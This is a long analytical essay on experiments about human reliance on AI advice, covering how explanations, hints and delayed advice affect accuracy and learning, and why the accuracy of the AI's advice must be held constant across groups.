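Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of questions. A new design raises people's accuracy by *g* percentage points on the questions the AI gets wrong, and lowers it by *l* points on the questions the AI gets right. People do better overall only if

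(1 − *a*) × *g* > *a* × *l*.

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time (*a* = 0.75), so each point of accuracy lost on the questions it got right cancelled three points gained on the questions it got wrong. Weighted this way, the gain of 19 points and the implied loss of about 5 nearly balanced, so overall accuracy barely changed. With an AI that is right 92.5% of the time, each point lost cancels more than 12 points gained.

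In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Three experiments compared AI advice that appeared with the photographs against advice, or extra information about it, that appeared later and only in some cases. None of the alternatives significantly changed overall accuracy.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer either immediately or only if they pressed a key. They pressed it on about 27% of the pairs. When they asked for advice, they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice they needed. On pairs the AI judged correctly, people were significantly more accurate when they always saw its answer.

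The second experiment, with 77 people, always displayed the AI's answer and varied when people saw a score for how similar the faces were. The score was a number with no reasons for people to weigh. Everyone saw it immediately on some pairs and had to ask for it on others, which they did about 13% of the time. When people asked for the score, they followed the AI less often. Kokje and colleagues think people asked because they already doubted the AI's answer. These doubts made people less accurate when the AI was right, and the researchers could not detect a benefit when it was wrong, perhaps because it was wrong so rarely.

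In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with no advice, some with immediate advice, and some with advice that appeared only if their first answer disagreed with the AI's. They could then change their answer. Both kinds of advice made people more accurate than no advice. The table breaks down their mistakes as a share of all decisions.

| | Immediate advice | Advice only after a disagreement |
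|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The first two experiments give some support to the claim about underreliance, but the table does not. People rejected correct advice on a smaller share of decisions when it appeared only after a disagreement. They followed correct advice less often when they saw it, but they saw it only on pairs they had just got wrong, which were probably harder than average.

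The fall in overreliance, from 2.12% to 0.90%, is also misleading. People who made the same mistake as the AI saw no advice, so Kokje and colleagues did not count the mistake as overreliance. With those cases included, people ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answers more often, on 2.82% of all decisions, since those who shared its mistake had no reason to reconsider.

Even so, people reached 93.2% accuracy with advice after a disagreement. This is only slightly above the AI's own 92.5%, but human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, as they did in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Asking for a first answer may therefore be worthwhile where a second opinion is valuable. Kokje and colleagues suggest using delayed advice for high-risk decisions such as passport control, where they would prefer too much scepticism to too little. However, their participants were not professionals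 and had little at stake beyond a bonus for the top 10%.

### From better decisions to lasting skill

The experiments on meals and faces tested people while the AI was helping them but did not test them afterward without it, so we don't know whether people who had waited, or had answered first, could then judge carbohydrates or faces better on their own. Memory research gives some reason to expect that they could, because making a first attempt is a form of practice. But practice teaches less when people never find out whether they were right, and participants in the first face-matching experiment received no feedback on their decisions.

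Single-session studies also can't show whether people keep thinking once a design becomes familiar. De Jong compares repeated prompts to security warnings, which people learn to dismiss without reading. A doctor who must give a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may think hard about it in the first week but type the first plausible answer by the tenth week. De Jong also suggests that people may come to depend on the prompts themselves, so that a professional who questions an AI's advice only when prompted may stop questioning it when the software changes.

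## Why the accuracy of the advice must be held constant

Both sides of this debate cite experiments in which people given more help did better or worse than people given less. The amount of help can explain such a difference only if the groups were otherwise alike, but the accuracy of the advice often differs between them unintentionally.

### How accuracy gets mixed up with information

Suppose a researcher gives one class a chatbot that fully explains fraction problems, and another class the same chatbot instructed to give only hints. The class with hints solves more problems. The hints may have made the students think, but there are other possible explanations.

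The chatbot may have been wrong more often when it gave full explanations than when it gave hints. A full solution to 5/6 − 1/3 has three steps. If the chatbot gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time. A hint that gives just the first step is right 95% of the time. The difference can also go the other way, because language models often solve problems more reliably when they write out their working. Accuracy was unequal in a Turkish school trial, where the tutor that gave hints made fewer errors than the one that gave answers.

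Errors also change how people use later advice. A student who notices that an explanation reaches an impossible answer, such as 4/3 for this problem, may ignore the next explanation even if it is correct. Students who see only the hint "check your denominators" will see few errors, so they have less reason to lose trust.

Finally, giving reasons can make advice more persuasive, which raises scores when the advice is right and lowers them when it is wrong. The same style of explanation could therefore look helpful in an experiment with an accurate AI and harmful in one with an inaccurate AI.

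### What people do after a mistake

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people assess 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. People reported less trust in the AI after it made a mistake, whether early or late, but they relied on its advice less only when the mistake came early. Both trust and reliance recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people who have seen a system work well are more tolerant of an occasional error. If so, giving two groups the same number of errors is not enough, because a group that sees its errors in the first few questions may use the advice less for a while.

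Following bad advice also seems to affect later trust and performance. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people who learned the outcome of each decision generally came to trust an accurate AI more. But when they had trusted the AI on a question and it did worse than they would have done alone, both their trust and their performance fell on the next question.

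People may rely only slightly less on an AI after it appears to make a mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases in which participants were at least 90% sure of something, the AI contradicted them, and they barely moved towards its recommendation. On the next question, they moved 0.7 percentage points less towards the AI's recommendation, after adjusting for differences between people, rounds and recommendations. The participants thought the AI was mistaken in these cases, but it may sometimes have been right.

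None of these experiments compared hints with explanations, but *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found that the timing of errors stopped mattering when people had more control over how they used an algorithm's predictions. A hint arguably leaves people more control than a finished answer does, so the same mistake at the same moment might damage trust less in a group given hints.

### Medical students with and without explanations

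*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how explanations change the influence of right and wrong advice. The study gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each. In each case, students had to choose one of five medicines for a patient, although the paper calls these decisions diagnoses. They divided 100 percentage points among the medicines according to how likely each was to be right, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half the students, chosen at random, also saw the AI's medical reasoning. In both groups, the AI was right in 11 of each student's 15 cases (73%).

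The table shows the average probability that students finally gave to the right medicine.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| All cases | 67.9% | 71.2% | +3.3 |

Explanations did the most harm when students initially favoured the right medicine and the AI then recommended a wrong one. These students finished with 35.7% on the right medicine without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations helped most when the student was initially wrong and the AI was right, raising the figure from 74.6% to 88.4%.

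A small difference in the AI's accuracy could have hidden all of this. If the explained advice had been right in 69% of cases instead of 73%, and students had responded in the same way, the two groups would have had about the same average score. At 65%, the group with explanations would have scored almost 4 points lower, and a researcher who looked only at the averages would have concluded that explanations do harm.

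We can also ask how accurate an AI must be before its explanations do more good than harm. If they add 6.3 points when it is right and subtract 4.9 when it is wrong, the net effect for an AI that is right on a share *p* of cases is

6.3*p* − 4.9(1 − *p*).

This is zero when *p* is about 0.44, and about +4.1 points when *p* is 0.8.

The abstract of an undated draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives smaller effects, with a gain of 4.3 points when the AI is right and a loss of 4.6 when it is wrong. If the AI is right a fraction *p* of the time, the net effect is then 4.3*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*), which is zero near *p* = 0.52 and about +2.5 points at *p* = 0.8. For an AI that is right half the time, these smaller effects imply that explanations do slight harm, while the larger ones imply that they help. The larger effects are more credible because they appear in the draft's results table,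 and because the smaller ones would imply an overall gain of about 1.9 points, when the draft reports 3.2.

Both calculations are only illustrations, because they assume that the two effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes. The effects would probably change, because people who discovered that an AI was wrong half the time would presumably pay less attention to its explanations, which would shrink both the gain and the loss.

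The effects also vary between groups of people, so there is no single level of accuracy above which explanations do more good than harm. In a trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement over no explanation. If correct explanations added nothing, explanations would do net harm whenever the advice was less than 100% accurate, though a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when a medical AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but that experienced primary care doctors benefited in both cases.

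### Following the AI more, or following it more wisely

More information can raise people's scores in two ways. It can help them tell right advice from wrong, or it can make them agree with the AI more often, which raises scores if the AI is usually right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates these two effects.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from photographs, once from specifications such as mileage, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict. Some people also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, which they call decomposed advice. Others also saw a written explanation, and others the separate verdicts with an explanation for each. The AI was correct on 75% of the cars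 in every group.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The people with the most information made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest of the AI's errors. Compared with people who saw only the combined verdict, they followed right advice about 10 points more often and overruled wrong advice about 8 points less often. This is close to what would happen if they had agreed with the AI more often whether or not it was right. When there are only two possible answers, that kind of change raises the score whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI had been right about only 40% of the cars, the same change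 would have lowered their score by about a point. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have been right 75% of the time, which is better than any group did.

The evidence about explanations alone is a little more favourable. Averaged over people with and without the separate verdicts, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of errors they overruled fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a small harm. The separate verdicts did cause a detectable harm, reducing the share of errors that people overruled from 41.9% to 35.8%.

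That harm came entirely from cars on which the separate verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right about 75% of them whether its verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that it was right, but people treated it as evidence. When the verdicts agreed, people overruled 25.0% of the AI's errors if they could see the verdicts and 37.5% if they could not. Seeing the verdicts disagree made almost no difference. If the AI had been more accurate when its verdicts agreed, as it might well be in practice, the experiment could not have shown that people were relying on agreement too much.

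### An older experiment and its reanalysis

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. They noticed that in earlier studies the AI was usually much better than the people it advised, so anything that made people defer to it would look like an improvement. So they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews that people had to classify as positive or negative, and on 65% of the logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

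For each task, some people worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Everyone who got advice saw the same AI answers to the same questions.

People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no detectable benefit. On the beer reviews, average accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, but the averages hid these opposite effects. Explanations written by a person did no better on the reviews than the AI's, and neither did a design that also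 gave the case for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure.

The book reviews were an exception. On the reviews the AI got wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence. Most people working without the AI had found these reviews easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing such obvious mistakes, and that this outweighed the persuasive effect of the explanations. That fits the research on trust after errors, but the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 book reviews, so the result may depend heavily on those eight.

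Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the LSAT part of the experiment. They use *reliance loss* for the points people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* for the points people lose by following it on the wrong questions.

Suppose someone disagrees with an AI on ten yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on six of them. A perfect judge would follow it on exactly those six and get all ten right. Someone who followed it on seven would get nine right if the seven included those six, so they would lose only one point by following it once too often. If they chose the seven at random, they would get 5.4 right on average (7 × 0.6 from following the AI, and 3 × 0.4 from not following it), losing another 3.6 points because they chose the wrong questions to follow it on.

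Guo and colleagues found something similar in the real data. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, with or without explanations, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The ideal decision-maker in their main analysis is a demanding standard because it has access to the experiment's results, but they report that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

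To reduce discrimination loss, which is the larger loss, people need information about which pieces of advice are likely to be wrong. An explanation that only makes people trust the AI more doesn't provide this, and neither does a hint or a delay that only makes them trust it less. A design that only raises or lowers reliance will appear to succeed or fail depending on how accurate the AI happens to be.

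### Three ways to deal with the problem

The simplest way to hold accuracy constant is to use an AI that is always correct, as Wu and colleagues did for logic puzzles and another experiment did for advice about meals. Every group then receives equally accurate advice and nobody loses trust because of an error, so differences between groups are much easier to attribute to the information each group received. This suits research on learning, since a teacher would want the material to be correct anyway. But without errors, researchers cannot observe overreliance or see whether explanations help people catch mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. If Khanna and colleagues had used only the cases in which their AI was right, they would have found a benefit of 6.3 points from explanations and missed the harm that explanations did when the AI was wrong.

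Researchers who want to study mistakes can instead give every group the same mistakes on the same questions in the same order, as Bansal and colleagues did, so that no group gets more errors, earlier errors, or errors on harder questions. This is easy when everyone sees the AI's answer and only some people see its reasons, but harder when one group gets hints. For 5/6 − 1/3, a researcher could base both kinds of help on the same wrong method. The full explanation would end in 4/3, while the hint would be "subtract the tops and the bottoms separately". Someone who reads the explanation can see at once that the answer is too large, but someone who reads the hint has to do the subtraction first. The two groups may therefore notice the same error at different rates and lose different amounts of trust.

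Two groups can get equally accurate answers while one of them also reads a good deal of faulty reasoning. A student who spots a bad reason may reject the advice even when it recommends the right medicine. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of text and visual explanations for medical images, allows for errors in both the answers and the explanations.

The third remedy is to report results separately for right and wrong advice. This reveals opposite effects that an average would hide, and it lets readers estimate what might happen with a better or worse AI. But it does not fix an experiment in which one group received more errors. People in that group may have trusted the AI less even when it was right. The questions may also differ in difficulty. If a chatbot gets hard problems wrong when it explains them but right when it gives hints, the problems with right explanations will be easier on average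 than those with right hints, and explanations will look better than they are. Results for wrong advice are also usually less precise, because a realistic AI makes few mistakes in a short experiment.

The best design for studying decisions made with an imperfect AI gives every group advice with the same errors and reports results separately for right and wrong advice. To measure learning, researchers would also need to test participants without the AI's help, which none of the experiments on medicines, used cars or reviews did in its main comparison.

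Even with this design, people may think some advice is more accurate than other advice when both are equally accurate. Khanna and colleagues used how far students changed their minds to estimate how accurate they thought the AI was. Suppose a student gives a medicine a 30% chance of being right, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four medicines, the student should move to about 82%. A student who moves to 90% is behaving as though the AI were right 84% of the time.

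By this measure, students without explanations treated correct recommendations as if the AI were right 83.9% of the time, and students with explanations treated them as if it were right 88.2% of the time. For wrong recommendations, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. Both groups therefore overestimated the AI, and explanations made them overestimate it more. Expressing the advice as probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", did not solve the problem. Students lost 6.6 points from explanations of wrong advice when they saw probabilities and 3.1 when they saw a single recommendation, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

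Equally accurate advice can also differ in usefulness. Bansal and colleagues' AI was right on 84% of both the beer reviews and the book reviews. It raised people's accuracy from 82% to 89% on the beer reviews, but by only about 2% on the book reviews, where it was seldom right about the ones people found difficult. Similarly, the hint "Check your denominators" and a full solution may both be correct on every problem, but the hint doesn't help a student who has already noticed that the denominators differ and doesn't know what to do next.

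## One revealed position against three: the logic-puzzle experiment

Wu and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy at 100%, varied how much of the answer it revealed, and then tested people without it.

### The puzzle and the groups

In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in order, using clues that together allowed only one order. A simple puzzle of this kind might have these clues:

- A is in position 1.
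- D comes immediately after B.
- E comes before C.
- C comes before F.
- F comes before B.

The answer is A, E, C, F, B, D. People had two attempts at each puzzle. After a wrong first attempt, they learned how many objects were in the right place and could change their order or keep it. Everyone, including people without AI, saw the correct order before the next puzzle. Some objects also had marks that indicated where they were more likely to go. For example, an object with a horizontal line was more likely to be in position 4. People could therefore improve by learning what the marks indicated as well as by reasoning better.

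Wu and colleagues recruited 160 American graduates online and analysed 132 of them. Participants solved puzzles alone for 8 minutes, practised for 20, and worked alone again for 8. Anyone who had not finished four puzzles in the first 8 minutes continued until they had. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three kinds of practice. Of those analysed, 42 had no AI, 47 could ask it for the position of one object, and 43 could ask for the positions of three. The simulated AI picked objects at random and revealed their correct positions. People could ask once per puzzle. They earned a point for each solved puzzle, but lost 0.2 points if they had asked for help on it. They knew about this deduction but not that the AI was always right.

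A revealed position is a hint, because the person still has to place the other objects. It gives part of the answer but none of the reasoning, like telling a student working on 5/6 − 1/3 only that the answer's denominator is 2. The experiment therefore compares revealing a small part of the answer with revealing a large part, and no participant received an explanation.

The main measure of skill was the *reward rate*, the number of objects in the right place divided by the minutes spent. Someone who places five objects correctly in 100 seconds has a reward rate of 3. The rate depends heavily on speed. A random order puts one object in the right place on average, so a person who submitted one every ten seconds would score about 6, higher than the stronger half of any group scored. Participants had no reason to do this, since only fully solved puzzles earned points. Still, a lower reward rate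 can mean slower, more careful work rather than less skill.

Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked before asking for help. For each puzzle, they divided that time by the total time spent, and they called a participant's average over all puzzles the *solo share*. If someone never asked for help on a puzzle, all the time up to their final submission counted as time alone.

### What a revealed position is worth

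Six objects can be arranged in 720 orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Knowing one object's position leaves 120 possible orders, and knowing three leaves 6. The table shows how much this would help someone who ignored the clues and guessed.

| | No AI | One position | Three positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders still possible | 720 | 120 | 6 |
| Objects right on average after one guess | 1 | 2 | 4 |
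| Chance of solving the puzzle in two attempts | 1 in 120 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 2 |

The last figure is so high because of the feedback between attempts. With three objects left to place, the first guess is right one time in six. Three times in six it gets one object right, which leaves three possible orders. Two times in six it gets none right, which leaves two. The chance of success is therefore 1/6 + (3/6 × 1/3) + (2/6 × 1/2) = 1/2, so someone given three positions could solve half the puzzles without reading the clues.

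A reveal is worth less to people who do read the clues, because the clues already fix the whole order. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, define the facts that software can explain in such a puzzle as those that follow logically from its constraints. Every position in Wu and colleagues' puzzles is such a fact, so people could work out any revealed position themselves, and the reveal only saves them the reasoning.

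How much reasoning a one-position hint saves depends on which object the AI picks. In the example above, someone who has used the first two clues has 24 possible orders left. Learning that B is in position 5 cuts these to 6, but learning that A is in position 1 rules out none, because the first clue already gave A's position. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their AI sometimes repeated a clue like this. Such repetition could make a one-position hint useless, but would usually waste only part of a three-position hint.

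A teacher would choose a hint with care, rather than reveal a randomly chosen position without giving a reason. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) describes software that can explain the simplest possible next step to someone stuck on a logic puzzle. In the example, it might point out that E must be in position 2, because A is in position 1 and the other objects all come after E. Choosing the simplest step takes some care. Foschini and colleagues give a Sudoku example in which a step that uses eight known numbers and one rule is easier to follow than one that uses four numbers and three rules.

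One position was also poor value, since the deduction was the same as for three: a solved puzzle earned 0.8 points instead of 1. Leaving time aside, asking was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of solving the puzzle by at least a quarter, for instance from 60% to 75%. Three positions could easily do that for someone who was stuck, but a single random position often could not. The help offered to the two AI groups therefore differed in value as well as in information, which may have affected who asked and when. Deducting points for each position would have removed one of these differences, and revealing positions at a fixed moment with no deduction would have removed both.

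### Practice and the test afterwards

Across all participants, the median reward rate rose from 1.89 in the first phase to 3.35 in the last. People without AI also improved, so practice alone evidently helped a good deal.

During practice, people who could ask for three positions had a higher reward rate than people without AI (p < 0.10). People who could ask for one position improved about as much as people without AI. In the final test, when nobody had help, the three-position group did not differ significantly from the group without AI, while the one-position group did worse (p = 0.08).

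On practice puzzles where people asked for three positions, they placed significantly more of the six objects correctly than the group without AI did. This gain is weak evidence of skill, because the help gave them three correct positions before they did any work, and guessing the rest would raise their average to four.

People did worse on puzzles where they used the one-position help than on puzzles where they didn't ask for it, and worse than the group without AI. The reveal didn't necessarily hurt them, because they probably asked for it on the puzzles they found hardest. They rated the help 3.44 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.00 for the three-position help (p < 0.05), but still asked for it on 22% of puzzles on average.

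Wu and colleagues conjecture that revealing one position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much simpler. Someone who has worked out that E, C and F come in that order, and then asks for help and learns where A is, may lose track of their reasoning and gain nothing from the hint. This seems plausible for a single puzzle, but less so as a cause of much lasting harm. If a puzzle took about two minutes, people would have completed about ten during practice and asked for help on about two. The whole deficit in the final test would then have to come from a couple of interruptions, or from the distraction of having the button on the screen.

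The deficit may not be real. A p-value of 0.08 means that if the one-position help had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Wu and colleagues count anything below 10% as significant, whereas psychologists usually require 5%, and they made many comparisons between groups, phases and levels of ability. At that threshold, about one in ten comparisons will look significant even when there is no real difference. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) offered one position per request at two lower prices. People with and without AI were about equally accurate afterwards, though those offered the cheapest help were slower.

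Wu and colleagues did not detect average harm from three positions, but their experiment could easily have missed it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that an experiment needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which he considers a typical effect in psychology. With just over 40 per group, the chance is a little under half. To show that an effect is negligible, which he defines as smaller than 0.2 standard deviations either way, researchers would need about 430 people per group.

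Wu and colleagues do not report a direct test of one position against three for the final phase, although that comparison matters most for this debate. They compared each AI group with the group without AI and found a difference for one but not the other. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) warn against drawing conclusions from such a pair of results, because one effect can pass the significance threshold and the other miss it even when they are nearly the same size. People who could ask for one position may have learned less than people who could ask for three, but the published tests don't establish this.

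### The average and the two halves

Wu and colleagues also split participants into a stronger and a weaker half by their reward rate in the first phase. These are the average reward rates in the final test.

| | No AI | Three positions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half | 4.82 | 5.19 | +0.37 |
| Weaker half | 3.36 | 2.63 | −0.73 |
| Gap between the halves | 1.46 | 2.56 | +1.10 |

Compared with people of similar ability who had no AI, the stronger half of those who could ask for three positions did somewhat better, and the weaker half did considerably worse. If the halves were equal in size, the overall averages would be 4.09 without AI and 3.91 with three positions, close enough that someone looking only at them could conclude that the help made no difference.

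In the three-position group, weaker participants asked for help on 37% of puzzles and stronger ones on 22%. Weaker participants also asked earlier, and their solo share was 0.81, against 0.91 for the stronger ones (p < 0.01). The weaker participants showed no clear gain from this help during practice, while the stronger ones outperformed their counterparts, particularly in the first ten minutes. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger people used the help selectively, while weaker people used it in place of their own reasoning. Kirschner and colleagues' theory suggests the opposite pattern, with beginners gaining most from fuller guidance, but by guidance they mean worked solutions, and a list of positions doesn't show how to solve the puzzle.

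The split is interesting but uncertain. Wu and colleagues report that the gap between the halves was significant with three positions (p < 0.01) and borderline without AI (p = 0.06). As with the main result, they don't test whether the two gaps differ from each other, which is the comparison that matters, but the published figures allow a rough check. If the p-value of 0.06 comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the gap of 1.46 without AI has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.75. Even if the other gap had no chance error, the difference of 1.10 between them would be only about 1.5 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.15. With a realistic amount of error in both, the p-value would be nearer 0.3. Each half of a group had only about 20 people, so a handful of unusually fast or slow participants could have produced much of the pattern.

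In the one-position group, the weaker and stronger halves both did worse in the final test than their counterparts without AI, but the difference was significant only for the weaker half (p < 0.05). This does not show that revealing one position hurt weaker people more than stronger ones.

Weaker participants who could ask for three positions were also the most likely to think they had found a strategy. They rated their agreement at 4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.04 for stronger participants in the same group. Without AI, the ratings were 4.13 for weaker participants and 4.06 for stronger ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the help made weaker participants overestimate their competence, which may have led them to learn less.

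The questionnaire can't quite support this. In the version printed with Wu and colleagues' follow-up, the statement is "I developed a strategy to improve my performance during the game." Asking for three positions and working out the other three is a strategy, and it may well have improved a weak player's performance while the help lasted. Someone who agreed for that reason was not overconfident. A better test would ask people, just before the final phase, how many puzzles they expected to solve alone, and compare that with how many they solved.

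### Heavy users and time alone

Of the 90 people with access to AI, 30 never asked for help. Wu and colleagues classed another 36 as light users, who asked for help on up to 40% of puzzles, and 24 as heavy users, who asked on more. They matched each user with someone who never asked for help but was about as fast and accurate in the first phase, then compared how the two did in the final test.

The heavy users were less accurate and slower than the people they were matched with. They placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly and took 115.5 seconds per puzzle, while their matches placed 4.99 correctly in 78.3 seconds (p < 0.01 for both differences). Light users were about as fast as their matches and slightly more accurate, with 4.95 objects correct against 4.61 (p = 0.08).

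These are the largest differences in the study, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user. Wu and colleagues matched people only on early speed and accuracy. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* explains that such matching, unlike random assignment, balances only what the researchers measured. Someone who began well but grew bored or tired during practice would probably have asked for more help and then done badly in the final test, even if the help had no effect on them. The same doubt applies to Liu and colleagues' finding that people who used AI for direct answers to fraction problems did worse afterwards than in their own opening test.

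The comparison is noisy. Neither matched group used any help, yet people matched with heavy users placed 4.99 objects correctly and people matched with light users placed 4.61. This 0.38 difference is slightly larger than the light users' apparent advantage over their matches. The heavy users' deficit is too large to dismiss as noise, though part of it may exist because their matches happened to do well. The comparison also pools people who got one position with people who got three, so it is not evidence about how much an AI should reveal.

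Wu and colleagues attribute most of these results to help displacing independent thinking. They cite the solo share, which was 0.95 without AI and 0.85 when people could ask for one position. On puzzles where people did ask, it was 0.65, meaning they typically asked about two-thirds of the way through, after trying the puzzle themselves.

But the measure doesn't count any time after a request as independent thinking. Someone who asks after 20 seconds, learns where one object belongs and then reasons for another 100 seconds has a solo ratio of 1/6 for that puzzle, though they did nearly all the work. This makes the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 hard to interpret. If people asked on 22% of puzzles, with a ratio of 0.65 on those and 0.95 on the rest, the average would be 0.88. Much of the drop comes from people asking for help at all, however hard they think afterwards.

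Less solo time also doesn't explain why revealing one position would do more harm than revealing three. The figures for the stronger and weaker halves imply an average solo share of about 0.86 in the three-position group, almost the same as the 0.85 in the one-position group. If lost solo time were the only cause, both groups should have fallen behind by about the same amount. Perhaps seeing three positions helped offset the lost time, for example by making the puzzle easy enough for people to finish and learn from. It is also possible that the difference in harm between the two groups was not real.

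### What a small hint was supposed to do

Wu and colleagues found no sign that the one-position group worked alone for longer than the three-position group or beat it in the final test, though both should have happened if supporters of limited help are right. The results are too uncertain to show that small hints do harm, but they count against the idea that an AI can make people think simply by revealing less of the answer.

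These results are less of a problem for the memory research behind the case for limited help. Bjork's desirable difficulties are ones that learners can overcome, but people who asked for one position often failed to finish the puzzle correctly. A hint such as "look for the object that has to come before all the others" reveals no position, but it would direct people to a method they could use again. Revealing random positions can't do that, whether the AI reveals one or three. An experiment that compared this kind of hint with three revealed positions might well find that the hint taught people more.

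The final test also came straight after practice, too soon to detect the kind of delayed benefit that Roediger and Karpicke found. A second test a few days later would have shown whether people who had struggled with one revealed position or none remembered more of what they had learned.

The same puzzles could be used to test whether limited help protects people from bad advice, if the AI sometimes made mistakes. Any wrong position conflicts with the clues, so a careful person can always catch the mistake. Researchers could compare how soon people notice it when the AI reveals one position and when it reveals three.

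## Withholding the answer while giving the reasoning or a warning

Wu and colleagues showed people a small or large part of a puzzle's answer, without the reasoning behind it. Other experimenters have withheld the answer and given people either the reasoning or a warning that a decision is important. Their results help show whether the amount of information matters more than which part the AI leaves out.

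### One fact, presented three ways

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one nutritional fact, such as avocados being high in fat. Each fact came up in three questions, mixed with questions about other facts. The first measured what the person already knew, the second came with some kind of help or feedback, and the third measured what the person had learned. There were eight facts and 24 questions in total, which took about six minutes.

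For some of the facts, the help came from a simulated AI. It was always right, although the instructions described it as right "most of the time but not always". Gajos and Mamykina tried three designs, each in a separate experiment:

- *Recommendation and explanation*: both appeared with the question.
- *Own answer first*: the person answered alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change the answer.
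- *Explanation only*: the explanation appeared with the question, and the AI recommended nothing.

Suppose the question is which of two meals has more fat, and only one contains avocado. With the first design, the person sees which meal the AI recommends and the sentence "Avocados are a significant source of fat". They can choose the recommended meal without reading the sentence. With the third design, they see only the sentence. To use it, they have to read it, notice which meal contains avocado, and infer that this meal probably has more fat. The third question depends on the same fact, so someone who learned it from the sentence should be able to answer on their own.

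For the other facts, the same people had no AI. After answering the second question, they found out whether they were right (the *verdict*), either alone or with the explanation the AI would have given.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as *normalized change*, which divides a person's gain by the largest gain that was possible:

*c* = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score).

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% right has made half the possible gain, so *c* is 0.5. When a score falls, the loss is divided by the first score instead. The *immediate benefit* is the change from the first question on each fact to the second, and *learning* is the change from the first to the third.

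| AI design | Immediate benefit with AI | Immediate benefit, verdict only | Learning with AI | Learning, verdict only | Learning, verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

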